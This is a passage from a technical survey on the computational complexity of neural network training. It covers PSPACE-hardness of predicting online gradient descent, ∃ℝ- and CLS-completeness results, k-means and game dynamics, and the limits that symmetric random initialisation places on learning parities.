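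Of the three theorems, only Abbe and Sandon's uses training to carry a long computation forward from one step to the next. The other two show that gradient descent can load data into a network that can already compute. If training stopped halfway, Abbe and Sandon's network would hold the half-finished computation in its weights, while the network of Goel and colleagues would hold half of the training set and no intermediate results.

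### Transformers

Goel and colleagues asked whether some natural way of training transformers could also match every short learning program. Nobody appears to have proved yet that one can. The proofs that transformers are Turing complete cover transformers with fixed weights, not the training process.

The main theorem of *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* is more relevant, because it connects short programs with small weights. It concerns looped transformers, which apply one block repeatedly, much as the convolutional network repeats its filter. Suppose every weight is a multiple of δ, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for some function. For large K, the network with the smallest weight norm that computes the function has about the same norm as K/log₂K weights of size δ. For a program of a million bits, that is around 50,000 such weights.

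Weight decay favours small weights. With the right strength of decay, the best solution to the training problem would therefore describe the data almost as briefly as the shortest suitable program. The training objective could then favour short programs directly, replacing random restarts. The paper also describes a 2026 proposal by Shaw and colleagues for an objective designed to find transformers that correspond to short programs.

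However, the theorem applies only to the best solution, and training may not reach it. The author's preliminary analysis suggests that drawing weights at random from a common distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not favour short programs in the same way. More generally, if one-way functions exist, no training method can always find the shortest explanation in polynomial time. Such a method would learn keyed cryptographic functions from examples, because each has a short program consisting of the key and a fixed procedure.

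## Putting the program in the data, and how hard training is to predict

In the constructions described so far, the program is in the network or its starting weights. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, put it in the training examples instead. They train a linear classifier, one of the simplest models in machine learning, with all its weights starting at zero. Any computation that fits in a limited memory can be encoded as a list of examples, and training on that list repeatedly, in the same order, makes the weights carry out the computation. Predicting the details of a training run can therefore be extremely hard, even when finding good weights is easy.

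### Storing bits in a linear classifier

Online gradient descent updates the weights w after every example x, as single-example SGD does, but an adversary may choose the examples. The classifier is a soft-margin support vector machine, which predicts a label of 1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), where y is the correct label. The loss is zero when w·x has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds y·x to the weights if y(w·x) is below 1 and does nothing if it is above 1. The full soft-margin loss also penalises large weights, but the basic construction omits this penalty.

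A weight of 1 stores "true", −1 stores "false", and 0 marks a bit that the program has not computed yet. A training example changes only weights whose inputs are non-zero, so the designer can leave the other weights unchanged by setting their inputs to zero. No example needs more than three non-zero inputs.

Because the update depends on the current weights, the same example can treat a true bit and a false bit differently. A NOT gate takes two examples, both with label 1 and a single non-zero input:

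| Input | y(w·x) if the bit is false | New weight | y(w·x) if the bit is true | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 3 | 4 | 1 (no change) |
| −2 | −6 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The first example moves the false bit above the true one, and the second shifts both down by 2.

Any Boolean circuit can be built from NAND gates, which output false only if both inputs are true. The NAND gate uses three weights, two for the inputs and one for the result:

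| Input bits | Weights after adding −1 to the third | After the example (−2, −2, −2) | After resetting the inputs | After adding 2 to the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| false, true | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| true, false | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| true, true | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, −3) | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, −1) |

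For the example (−2, −2, −2), y(w·x) is −2 times the sum of the weights, which gives 6, 2, 2 and −2. Only the last value is below 1, so only the last row changes. Resetting a weight to 0 takes two examples. An input of −2 makes the weight −1, whether it was 1 or −1, and an input of 1 then raises it to 0.

The NAND gate erases its two inputs, so the designer first copies them into spare weights. Each copy takes five training examples and the gate takes seven, so each NAND gate in a circuit uses 17. All the labels in this basic version are 1, so the program lies entirely in the examples' inputs and their order.

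### Repeating the list to iterate a circuit

Take a circuit with as many outputs as inputs. One pass through the list of examples does five things:

1. It sets any input bits that are still unset to false, which has an effect only on the first pass.
2. It evaluates the gates in order.
3. It changes the first weight from 0 to 1 if the output equals a chosen target string.
4. It copies the output bits into the input bits.
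5. It resets the gates' weights to 0.

The next pass applies the circuit to its own previous output. For example, a circuit that adds 1 to a 100-bit number needs fewer than 1,000 gates, so about 1,100 weights and 20,000 examples are enough. If the target is the string with every bit true, the first weight becomes positive only after 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 passes. The examples specify a single round of computation, and the results of each round exist only in the weights.

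### The question that is PSPACE-complete

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. It includes every problem solvable in polynomial time, because a machine can't fill more memory than it has time to write. It also includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, because a machine can try every possible solution and reuse the same memory. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. One PSPACE-complete problem is deciding which player can force a win in a version of chess for boards of any size. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves such problems.

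Suppose online gradient descent with the soft-margin update starts from all-zero weights and cycles through a given list of labelled examples in a fixed order. Chatziafratis and colleagues ask whether the first weight ever becomes positive.

This question about the weights is PSPACE-hard, because deciding whether a repeatedly applied circuit ever outputs a given string is PSPACE-complete. The question is PSPACE-complete under the promise that the weights stay bounded and need only polynomially many bits, because a machine can then simulate training in polynomial memory and use a counter to tell when the weights must have begun to repeat. The lists that encode circuits satisfy this promise.

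Small changes to the construction make other questions just as hard, such as whether a full pass ever leaves the weights unchanged or whether the length of the weight vector ever exceeds a given threshold.

### Why a convex loss does not prevent this

Training with the hinge loss need not settle at the minimum and stop computing, even though the loss is convex and so has no local minimum worse than the global one. Each update follows the loss on a single example, and with a fixed learning rate it can overshoot the minimum of the average loss.

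The two examples of the NOT gate show this. Their average loss is lowest at w = 1/4, where it is 0.75. If training alternates between the two examples starting from a weight of −1, the weight moves to 3, 1, 1 and back to −1, and repeats this cycle forever.

The construction works for any fixed learning rate η if the designer divides all the inputs by √η, which multiplies the weights by √η. With η = 0.0001, the NOT gate uses inputs of 400 and −200, the bits are 0.01 and −0.01, and the minimum is at 0.0025. Chatziafratis and colleagues describe such a run as nearly converging from afar and astonishingly complex up close. They cite the standard guarantee for online gradient descent, which limits how much worse it does than the best fixed weights.

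This description fits the distance between the weights and the minimum better than it fits the loss. Rescaling leaves every product w·x unchanged, so the losses don't shrink. The average loss on the two NOT examples is still 1.5 when the bit is true and 2.5 when it is false, however small the learning rate. This is consistent with the guarantee, because with a fixed learning rate its bound on the excess loss grows with the squared length of the gradients, so the larger inputs exactly offset the smaller learning rate.

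A learning rate that falls during training is harder to handle, because the stored bits then need a different scale on every pass, while the list of examples stays the same. A single pass can still evaluate a circuit once. Predicting the exact result of that pass is P-complete, which means it can be done in polynomial time, but parallel processors probably can't speed it up much.

Weight decay is less of a problem here than for circuits protected by flat regions, because the designer knows how much each bit has shrunk at any point in the list and can scale the next example to match. The proof covers decay that multiplies the weights by a factor between 1/√2 and 1 at each step.

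The construction depends on the threshold in the hinge loss. If a linear model uses squared error instead, each update multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Any sequence of such updates has the same form, so no sequence of them can compute NAND, because the results for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must have the same sum as those for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For NAND, the sums are 0 and 2. These runs are also easy to predict. One can combine a whole pass into a single matrix and square it repeatedly, so jumping ahead 2¹⁰⁰ passes takes about 200 matrix multiplications if the entries have limited precision.

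A ReLU unit restores the threshold, and Chatziafratis and colleagues extend their theorem to a single ReLU unit with squared error and to a ReLU unit followed by one more trainable weight. In the larger network, every gate changes the added weight, so extra examples have to return it to 1. A NOT gate takes 14 examples instead of two, and some weights reach 227,320 along the way.

### The choice and order of the data

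In practice, some training runs go through their data in the same order on every pass, and the theorem covers this form of SGD. But the designer has to choose both the examples and their order. Swapping the two examples of the NOT gate loses the bit, because a weight of 1 goes to −1 and then to 3, while a weight of −1 stays at −1 and then also goes to 3. Shuffling the data before each pass would scramble the program, and the theorem doesn't apply to that case.

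The gates also don't correct errors. Suppose the input that resets one gate's weight is −1.999 instead of −2. Each time the weight holds a true bit, the reset leaves 0.001 behind. After about 500 such resets the leftover reaches 0.5, and the gate starts to misread its bits. The basic construction avoids this because all its numbers are simple fractions that a computer stores exactly.

The theorem is better evidence about how hard training can be to predict than about what it can learn, because there is no unknown target to learn here.

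### Three different hardness questions

The claim that training is computationally hard can refer to any of three problems. A linear classifier with the soft-margin loss separates them clearly:

| Problem | Result for more general models or functions | Linear classifier with soft-margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any weights bring the loss below a threshold | NP-complete or harder | Polynomial time |
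| Find any point where gradient descent would stop | Complete for the class CLS | Polynomial time |
| Predict whether a given run ever reaches a certain state | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |

Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that finding suitable weights is hard even for tiny networks. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates their theorem, deciding whether a network of three on/off units (two hidden and one output) can correctly classify a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP.

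With continuous activation functions, the problem is probably harder still. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that it is complete for ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes NP, and researchers believe it is larger. One reason is that the only solutions may be irrational, so one can't simply write a solution down and check it.

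Their proof used specially designed patterns of connections. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that the problem is just as hard for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. All these results concern the worst possible data sets, so they don't imply that training is hard on typical ones.

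Gradient descent is guaranteed only to find a point where it can make no further progress, which may not give the best weights. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to find such a point by any method. The input is a function on a bounded region, its gradient, a step size and a precision ε. A solution is any point from which the next step lowers the function by less than ε. A solution always exists and is easy to check, so the problem can't be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers think is false.

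Fearnley and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for CLS (continuous local search), even when the region is a square. They also proved that CLS is exactly the overlap of two older classes, PLS and PPAD. PLS covers searches that keep moving to a better neighbour until there is none. PPAD covers problems that amount to following a path from one end to the other in an exponentially large graph. Given any problem from PLS and any from PPAD, a polynomial-time algorithm for CLS would solve at least one of them, and researchers believe both classes are hard.

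The hardness appears only at very high precision. Suppose the function lies between 0 and 10 and ε is 0.001. Every step before the stopping point lowers the function by at least 0.001, so gradient descent stops within 10,000 steps. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same bound is about 10³¹ steps. For convex functions, other methods find a stopping point efficiently even at that precision. The theorem allows any function that a small arithmetic circuit can compute, so it doesn't show that the losses of ordinary networks are this difficult.

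Predicting a particular training run is different from finding the best weights, because the answer depends on the path. Fearnley and colleagues compare this to the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming (optimising a linear function under linear constraints). The path of the simplex method can encode any PSPACE computation, yet other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. Similarly, someone can find the best weights for a soft-margin classifier without being able to predict the path online gradient descent will take.

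### Clustering and games

Other simple procedures can also run programs as a by-product. The k-means method, for example, divides data points into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Roughgarden and Wang (2016) proved in *The Complexity of the k-means Method* that computing the final centres from given points and starting centres is PSPACE-complete.

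In this construction, a cluster's centre represents a bit by moving into either a "true" region or a "false" one. When the centres for the two inputs of a NAND gate move, they take nearby data points away from a third cluster. The points that cluster loses determine where its centre moves next. Further clusters return the centres to their starting positions with the output as the new input, and n layers of these clusters can run the circuit 2ⁿ times.

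K-means lowers its loss at every iteration. Like a Hopfield network, it can compute with a falling loss without an exponentially large table, but the distances in the construction grow rapidly from one gate to the next.

k-means is nevertheless very fast in practice. Roughgarden and Wang cite a proof that if someone adds Gaussian noise to the data points, the expected running time is polynomial in the input size and in 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The slow cases therefore depend on precise positions. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove no comparable result for online gradient descent.

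In games, the difficulty can go beyond PSPACE. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied replicator dynamics, in which the share xᵢ of each action changes continuously according to

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax).

Here A is the table of payoffs, (Ax)ᵢ is the payoff of action i, and x·Ax is the average payoff. Actions that do better than average become more common. Replicator dynamics and continuous-time online gradient descent are learning rules from the same family that differ only in the term that keeps the strategy from changing too abruptly.

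They proved that for some game, these dynamics simulate a universal Turing machine. Whether the dynamics ever enter a given set of states is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The proof takes an existing system of polynomial equations that simulates a Turing machine and translates it into a game with at most about 10¹⁷ actions.

The theorem relies on continuous time and exact real numbers. Andrade and colleagues proved only that multiplicative weights, the discrete-time version, can simulate machines for a limited number of steps when the step size is small enough. Their error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, and they leave open whether the discrete-time version can simulate every machine.

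In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and economists have long looked for learning rules that always lead to one. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe two families of rules that do so in almost all games, but under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can compute even a single step of either. They conjecture that every such rule has this problem unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time solutions. Each step of gradient descent is easy to compute, and only its long-run behavior is hard to predict.

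### Undecidability and training

An actual network has finitely many possible settings, so a training run on a fixed list of examples can in principle be followed until it repeats. Questions about such a run are therefore decidable, so an undecidability theorem has to idealise training.

The theorem with the closest wording is in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms* (Sehra, Flores and Montañez, 2021). The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every learning algorithm and data set, whether the learner will underfit forever, that is, never capture enough information from the data. The proof uses a learner that starts with a constant prediction, simulates an arbitrary Turing machine, and memorises the data only if that machine halts. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting* (Bashir, Montañez and colleagues, 2020) had used the same approach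 for overfitting.

Both theorems assume that the learner may be any program, so they don't concern gradient descent on a given network. Sehra and colleagues note that underfitting may be detectable for learners with a fixed capacity. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a learning task can be completed, but this result doesn't address any particular training run.

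According to *Computability of Optimizers* (2023), no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss for a certain shallow network. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) extends the ∃ℝ result to other activation functions, showing that deciding whether suitable weights exist is as hard as solving systems of equations that may contain those functions. With sine units, these equations can require a variable to be a whole number, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is whole. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide in general whether a network with sine units has weights with a low enough error. This result assumes that weights can have unlimited size and precision. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem might also be undecidable for activation functions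 that are not algebraic, such as those built from exponentials.

No published theorem appears to show that the course of gradient descent on one fixed network is undecidable. But with exact arithmetic, such a theorem should follow from combining Redwood Research's state machine with Siegelmann and Sontag's way of storing a tape as fractions. If every label is 0 and each stored number has its own output, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 could run a universal Turing machine. The loss would reach zero when the stored numbers stopped changing, and the designer could arrange for them to stop only if the machine halts.

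This argument requires a tape of unlimited length. The machine in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* has a tape of fixed length, so an algorithm can always decide whether the machine halts.

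## What ordinary starting weights allow

In ordinary training, the software draws each starting weight independently at random, usually from a Gaussian or another distribution that is symmetric around zero. Nobody designs the weights or the training examples to encode a program. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) proved in *On the non-universality of deep learning* that gradient descent from such a start is no longer universal, as long as there is some noise in the gradients or the labels.

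### Why one parity is as hard as all of them

In this example, the first layer is fully connected, meaning every input feeds every unit, and its starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. The target is the parity of the first and third of three inputs.

1. Swap inputs 2 and 3 in every training example, and swap the starting weights on those two inputs as well. Every unit receives the same sum as before, so every error is the same, and each gradient step makes the same changes with the two sets of weights exchanged.
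2. The swapped starting weights were exactly as likely to come up as the original ones. Over many random starts, training therefore succeeds equally often on both data sets.
3. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, swapping two of them leaves their distribution unchanged. Only the target differs, and it is now the parity of positions 1 and 2.
4. The same holds for any other reordering. Training therefore succeeds equally often on every parity with the same number of positions, and this is also its success rate on one chosen at random.

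A designer who knows the target function can build it into the starting weights, but random starting weights don't depend on the target. With a random start, a lower bound for the whole class of functions therefore applies to each function in it.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà combine this argument with a sharper version of Abbe and Sandon's noise bound. They consider gradient descent on exact averages, clip the gradient of the network's output to a length of at most R, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight at each step. With labels of 1 and −1, a network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 1. After T steps with learning rate γ, the probability that training has brought the error down to 1 − ε is at most

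γ·R·√(T·C) / (2σ) + C/ε.

C is the alignment of the target, the largest average squared correlation that any one function can have with all the reordered versions of the target. For a parity, it is 1 divided by the number of subsets of the same size. For a parity of 50 out of 100 bits, with R = 1,000, a learning rate of 0.01, a million steps and σ = 10⁻⁶, the probability of improving on the constant output by even 0.01 is at most 0.000016. For 2 out of 100 bits, the bound is far above 1, so it rules nothing out.

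### What a symmetric start can learn

If the distribution of the starting weights is symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of an input makes no difference either. Abbe and Boix-Adserà use this to determine which functions of d bits a fully connected network can begin to learn from noisy averages with polynomial resources. Every function of d bits is a weighted sum of parities. Training can do noticeably better than a constant output exactly when the function has a noticeable correlation with a parity of very few of the bits or of nearly all of them. If a network of any depth can do this, a two-layer network can too.

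Parities of nearly all positions are on this list because of a property of weights that are all 1 or −1. If a unit has such weights, changing the sign of one input changes the unit's total by 2 and flips the parity of all the inputs, so the total determines the parity. The positive result uses starting weights of 1, −1 and 0 for this reason. With Gaussian weights, networks in several experiments failed to learn the full parity. Symmetry can't explain that failure, because reordering the inputs leaves the full parity unchanged. The 2025 paper on fixed parities mentioned earlier bounds the gradient directly, so it doesn't need the symmetry argument.

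Symmetry also limits how quickly training can find the few inputs that a function depends on. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, training can find x₁ from its own correlation with the label, then x₂ with the help of x₁, and then x₃. In x₁x₂x₃ + x₄, it has to find the three inputs of the product together. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that learning x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ accurately from d inputs takes at least on the order of d³ steps if the noise, the learning rate and the clipping length stay fixed as d grows.

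These bounds also require symmetric data. A fully connected network with a random start learns just as well from photographs whose pixels have all been scrambled in the same way. But the scrambled photographs don't follow the original distribution, so step 3 fails and the lower bound doesn't apply. Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data rarely have the required symmetry and leave open what happens when the symmetry is approximate. Other architectures also have less symmetry. A transformer without position information, for example, treats all orders of its tokens alike, but not all orders of the numbers that represent each token.

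### Single-example SGD and noisy labels

For single-example SGD without gradient noise, Abbe and Boix-Adserà add noise to the labels instead and rely on a cryptographic assumption. Their target function is the sum of d inputs, each 1 or −1, modulo 8. The function is known, so a designer could build it into the network. But learning it from a symmetric random start is as hard as learning a version in which someone has secretly flipped the signs of some inputs.

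That version hides a parity. If k inputs have flipped signs, the new sum is

old sum − 2k + 4 · (number of −1s among those k inputs).

For the input (1, 1, −1, 1) with flips at positions 1 and 3, this gives 2 − 4 + 4 = 2, which matches the direct sum −1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Modulo 8, the last term is 0 if the number of −1s at the flipped positions is even and 4 if it is odd. Anyone who can predict the label can therefore compute the parity of the input over the hidden subset.

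Gaussian elimination finds such a subset from clean labels but fails when the labels are noisy. Under the standard assumption that no polynomial-time method can learn parities from noisy labels, SGD from a symmetric random start can't learn the sum modulo 8 to within an average squared error of 0.0001. The result also holds for mini-batches and for repeated passes over one training set.

This theorem doesn't show that random starts are worse than designed ones when the target is unknown. With noisy labels, no efficient method can learn the hidden version, so Abbe and Sandon's network can't either. With clean labels, the symmetry argument leads only to the class of all parities, and no lower bound follows because an efficient algorithm can learn that class. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem on two-layer networks is one of the few that hold without either kind of noise.

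### Starting with an output near zero

Random starting weights are often small, so the network's first outputs are close to 0. A designer can also make these outputs exactly 0 by adding pairs of units that cancel. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) studied how starting with outputs at or near 0 affects training on averages that are accurate only to within an error τ.

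If the gradient at the start is shorter than τ, the error can cancel it and the weights may never change. Success is therefore guaranteed only if the first gradient is at least τ long. Close to the start, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. This model, the tangent kernel, has the same first gradient, so it must do better than a constant output of 0. With half the squared error as the loss, its loss is lower by at least τ²/(2G²), where G² is the largest possible sum of the squared gradient length and the squared output. With G = 100 and τ = 1, this is 0.00005, compared with a starting loss of 0.5.

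Such a small advantage may be enough for training to succeed. In one experiment, the label was the parity of 7 of the 128 input bits, and some of the inputs came from a distribution in which 1 was more common than −1. This gave each of the 7 bits a weak correlation with the label. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network learned the parity, though no fixed set of features, even with one feature for every weight in the network, could do much better than always giving the same output.

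Some problems, however, can be solved only if the network's initial output is non-zero. Suppose 97% of the examples are random 100-bit inputs labelled with the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. The other 3% all have the same input, with 1 at the positions in the subset and −1 elsewhere, and their labels are 1 or −1 with equal probability. These examples reveal the subset, but if the network outputs 0, their contributions to the average gradient cancel out.

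Malach and colleagues instead start with a network that outputs −1. Its average error is −1, so the gradient contains the average of each input bit, which is 0.03 inside the subset and −0.03 outside it. The network also adds a small constant to each input so that all the weights rise. One step with a learning rate of 0.25 then moves the weights inside the subset to 0.04 and the others to 0.01. From then on, the network outputs the parity of the positions whose weights are at least 0.03. If the starting output is exactly 0 and the gradient errors are polynomially small, no network of polynomial size is guaranteed to do better than the constant output on all such problems, however many steps it takes.

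Single-example SGD avoids this limit. The network of Goel and colleagues, for instance, outputs 0 while it stores its examples.

### Learned features and random features

Karchmer and Malach proved that a weighted sum of random functions can approximate most functions that large-batch, low-precision training can learn under every input distribution. This holds for any starting weights, including designed ones.

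The random functions come from the class of targets. We draw a function g from the class and one labelled example, and reverse the sign of g if it gets that example wrong. If the class is learnable under these conditions, g then predicts new labels slightly better than chance on average. Boosting, a standard method for combining weak predictors, can turn many such functions into an accurate predictor. g would be almost useless for uniformly random inputs and parities, because different parities are uncorrelated.

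The proof bounds the number of random functions by a polynomial, roughly the 24th power of T·p/ρ², where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights and ρ the gradient precision. With a million steps, a billion weights and ρ = 2⁻⁸, this bound is more than 10⁴⁷⁵, so the theorem doesn't offer a practical substitute for training.

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) seems to point the other way. It constructs a class of functions that a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights learns for every input distribution. Linear predictors on fixed features would need a number of features that grows faster than any power of the training time. Each input has m blocks of m² bits, and the label is 1 if at least one block meets its own hidden condition, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off".

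The algorithm trains the hidden layer with one step on a single batch, using only the sign of each derivative. While computing that gradient, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to every hidden unit's bias for every example. SGD then trains only the output weights, one example at a time.

The noise helps here because, in a very wide layer, it switches some units on for only a few examples in the batch, so these units receive gradients from those examples alone. For example, in a block of four bits, a unit might respond only to 1101 and 1100, which both have bits 1 and 2 on and bit 3 off. After the step, the unit can count how many of these three features a new input lacks. If the two examples met the block's hidden condition, an input with a count of zero must meet it too. Isolating examples by chance in this way takes an enormous number of units, whereas Abbe and Sandon's network is designed to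 isolate them.

The two theorems differ in almost every condition:

| Condition | 2025 theorem on random features | 2026 separation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Any | Independent and random |
| Batch size b | At least on the order of log(T·p/δ)/ρ² | One batch for the hidden layer, then single examples |
| Precision | Gradients rounded to multiples of ρ | No rounding |
| Noise | Worst-case errors of up to 3ρ/4 | Gaussian noise on the hidden biases in the first step |
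| Task of the fixed features | Approximate most functions in the class | Represent every function in the class exactly |

They don't conflict, mainly because of the last row. Karchmer and Malach give a class of functions on n bits for which exact representation takes a number of features exponential in n^(1/4), but approximating most of them takes a number of features that depends only on the permitted error.

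Both theorems apply to the same class. According to Barzilai, Patel had already shown in 2026 that statistical queries can learn this class with a complexity whose logarithm grows roughly as m^(2/3). Karchmer and Malach's argument then implies that random functions can approximate most of the targets, and that the logarithm of the number of functions sufficient for this is of the same order. Representing all the targets exactly, however, takes at least 2^(cm) features for some constant c. The proven advantage of training is therefore over fixed features that must make no errors, even though the trained network may make some.

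### A random walk instead of independent examples

The symmetry argument shows that one parity is as hard to learn as its whole class, but how hard the class is depends on the data. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) replace independent examples with a random walk, in which each input differs from the previous one in at most one bit. Flipping a bit changes a parity's label only if that bit belongs to the hidden subset, so each flip reveals whether the flipped bit is relevant. For a parity of 5 out of 50 bits, which has 2.1 million possible subsets, a walk that flips a bit in 90% of its steps takes about 127 steps on average to flip every relevant bit at least once.

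To use this information, the network trains its first layer with a temporal-difference loss, which compares the change in the label from one example to the next with the change in the output. The first-layer weights start at 0, so the output doesn't change at first, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the change in the label times the change in that weight's input. For an irrelevant bit, this product is always zero. For a relevant bit of a parity, it is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and averages to zero in the long run, so training on exact averages would remove the signal. Over a batch of B examples, though, an imbalance on the order of 1/√(B·d) usually remains, and a learning rate proportional to √(B·d) amplifies it enough to make the relevant weights clearly nonzero.

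SGD on the output weights then fits the function. For any function that depends on a fixed number of bits, each with enough influence on the label, the number of examples needed grows almost in proportion to d. The number of training steps grows much faster with the reliability required, since halving the allowed probability of failure multiplies the steps used in the proof by about 260,000.

Starting the first layer at zero isn't standard practice, but the experiments used a more ordinary set-up, a four-layer ReLU network with all layers trained together, one example at a time. The network learned the parity of 5 out of 50 bits when the examples came from a random walk, but not when they were independent. Squared error also worked on the random walk, sometimes better than the temporal-difference loss, though Cornacchia and colleagues have no proof for that case. They prove that with large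 batches, noisy gradients and a standard loss, the random walk gives no substantial advantage, because its correlations average out within each batch.

### Whether the constructions matter for practice

Abbe and colleagues prove their universality theorems with constructions that need a carefully built network and "an extremely particular initialization". They write that modern deep learning doesn't behave like these constructions, and they don't present the theorems as an explanation for its success. Abbe and Boix-Adserà describe Abbe and Sandon's network as far from the architectures that work in practice. Barzilai writes that researchers strongly believe ordinary networks can't learn parities efficiently.

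The constructions are still valuable because they rule out a category of impossibility proofs. For any task that an efficient algorithm can learn, Abbe and Sandon's theorem supplies a neural network that learns it by single-example SGD. A proof that gradient descent cannot learn such a task must therefore assume a restriction that excludes this network, such as symmetric starting weights, noisy gradients or large batches with coarse rounding. Abbe and Boix-Adserà give this as one reason lower bounds for SGD are so difficult to prove.

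Abbe and colleagues therefore see their work as a guide to which restrictions to study. They would like to find a class of starting weights broad enough to include successful networks and narrow enough to explain which tasks those networks can learn. Symmetry is a natural candidate, but it applies only to training from scratch. When developers fine-tune a model, the starting weights come from earlier training and are no longer symmetric across inputs, so the limits derived from symmetry don't apply.
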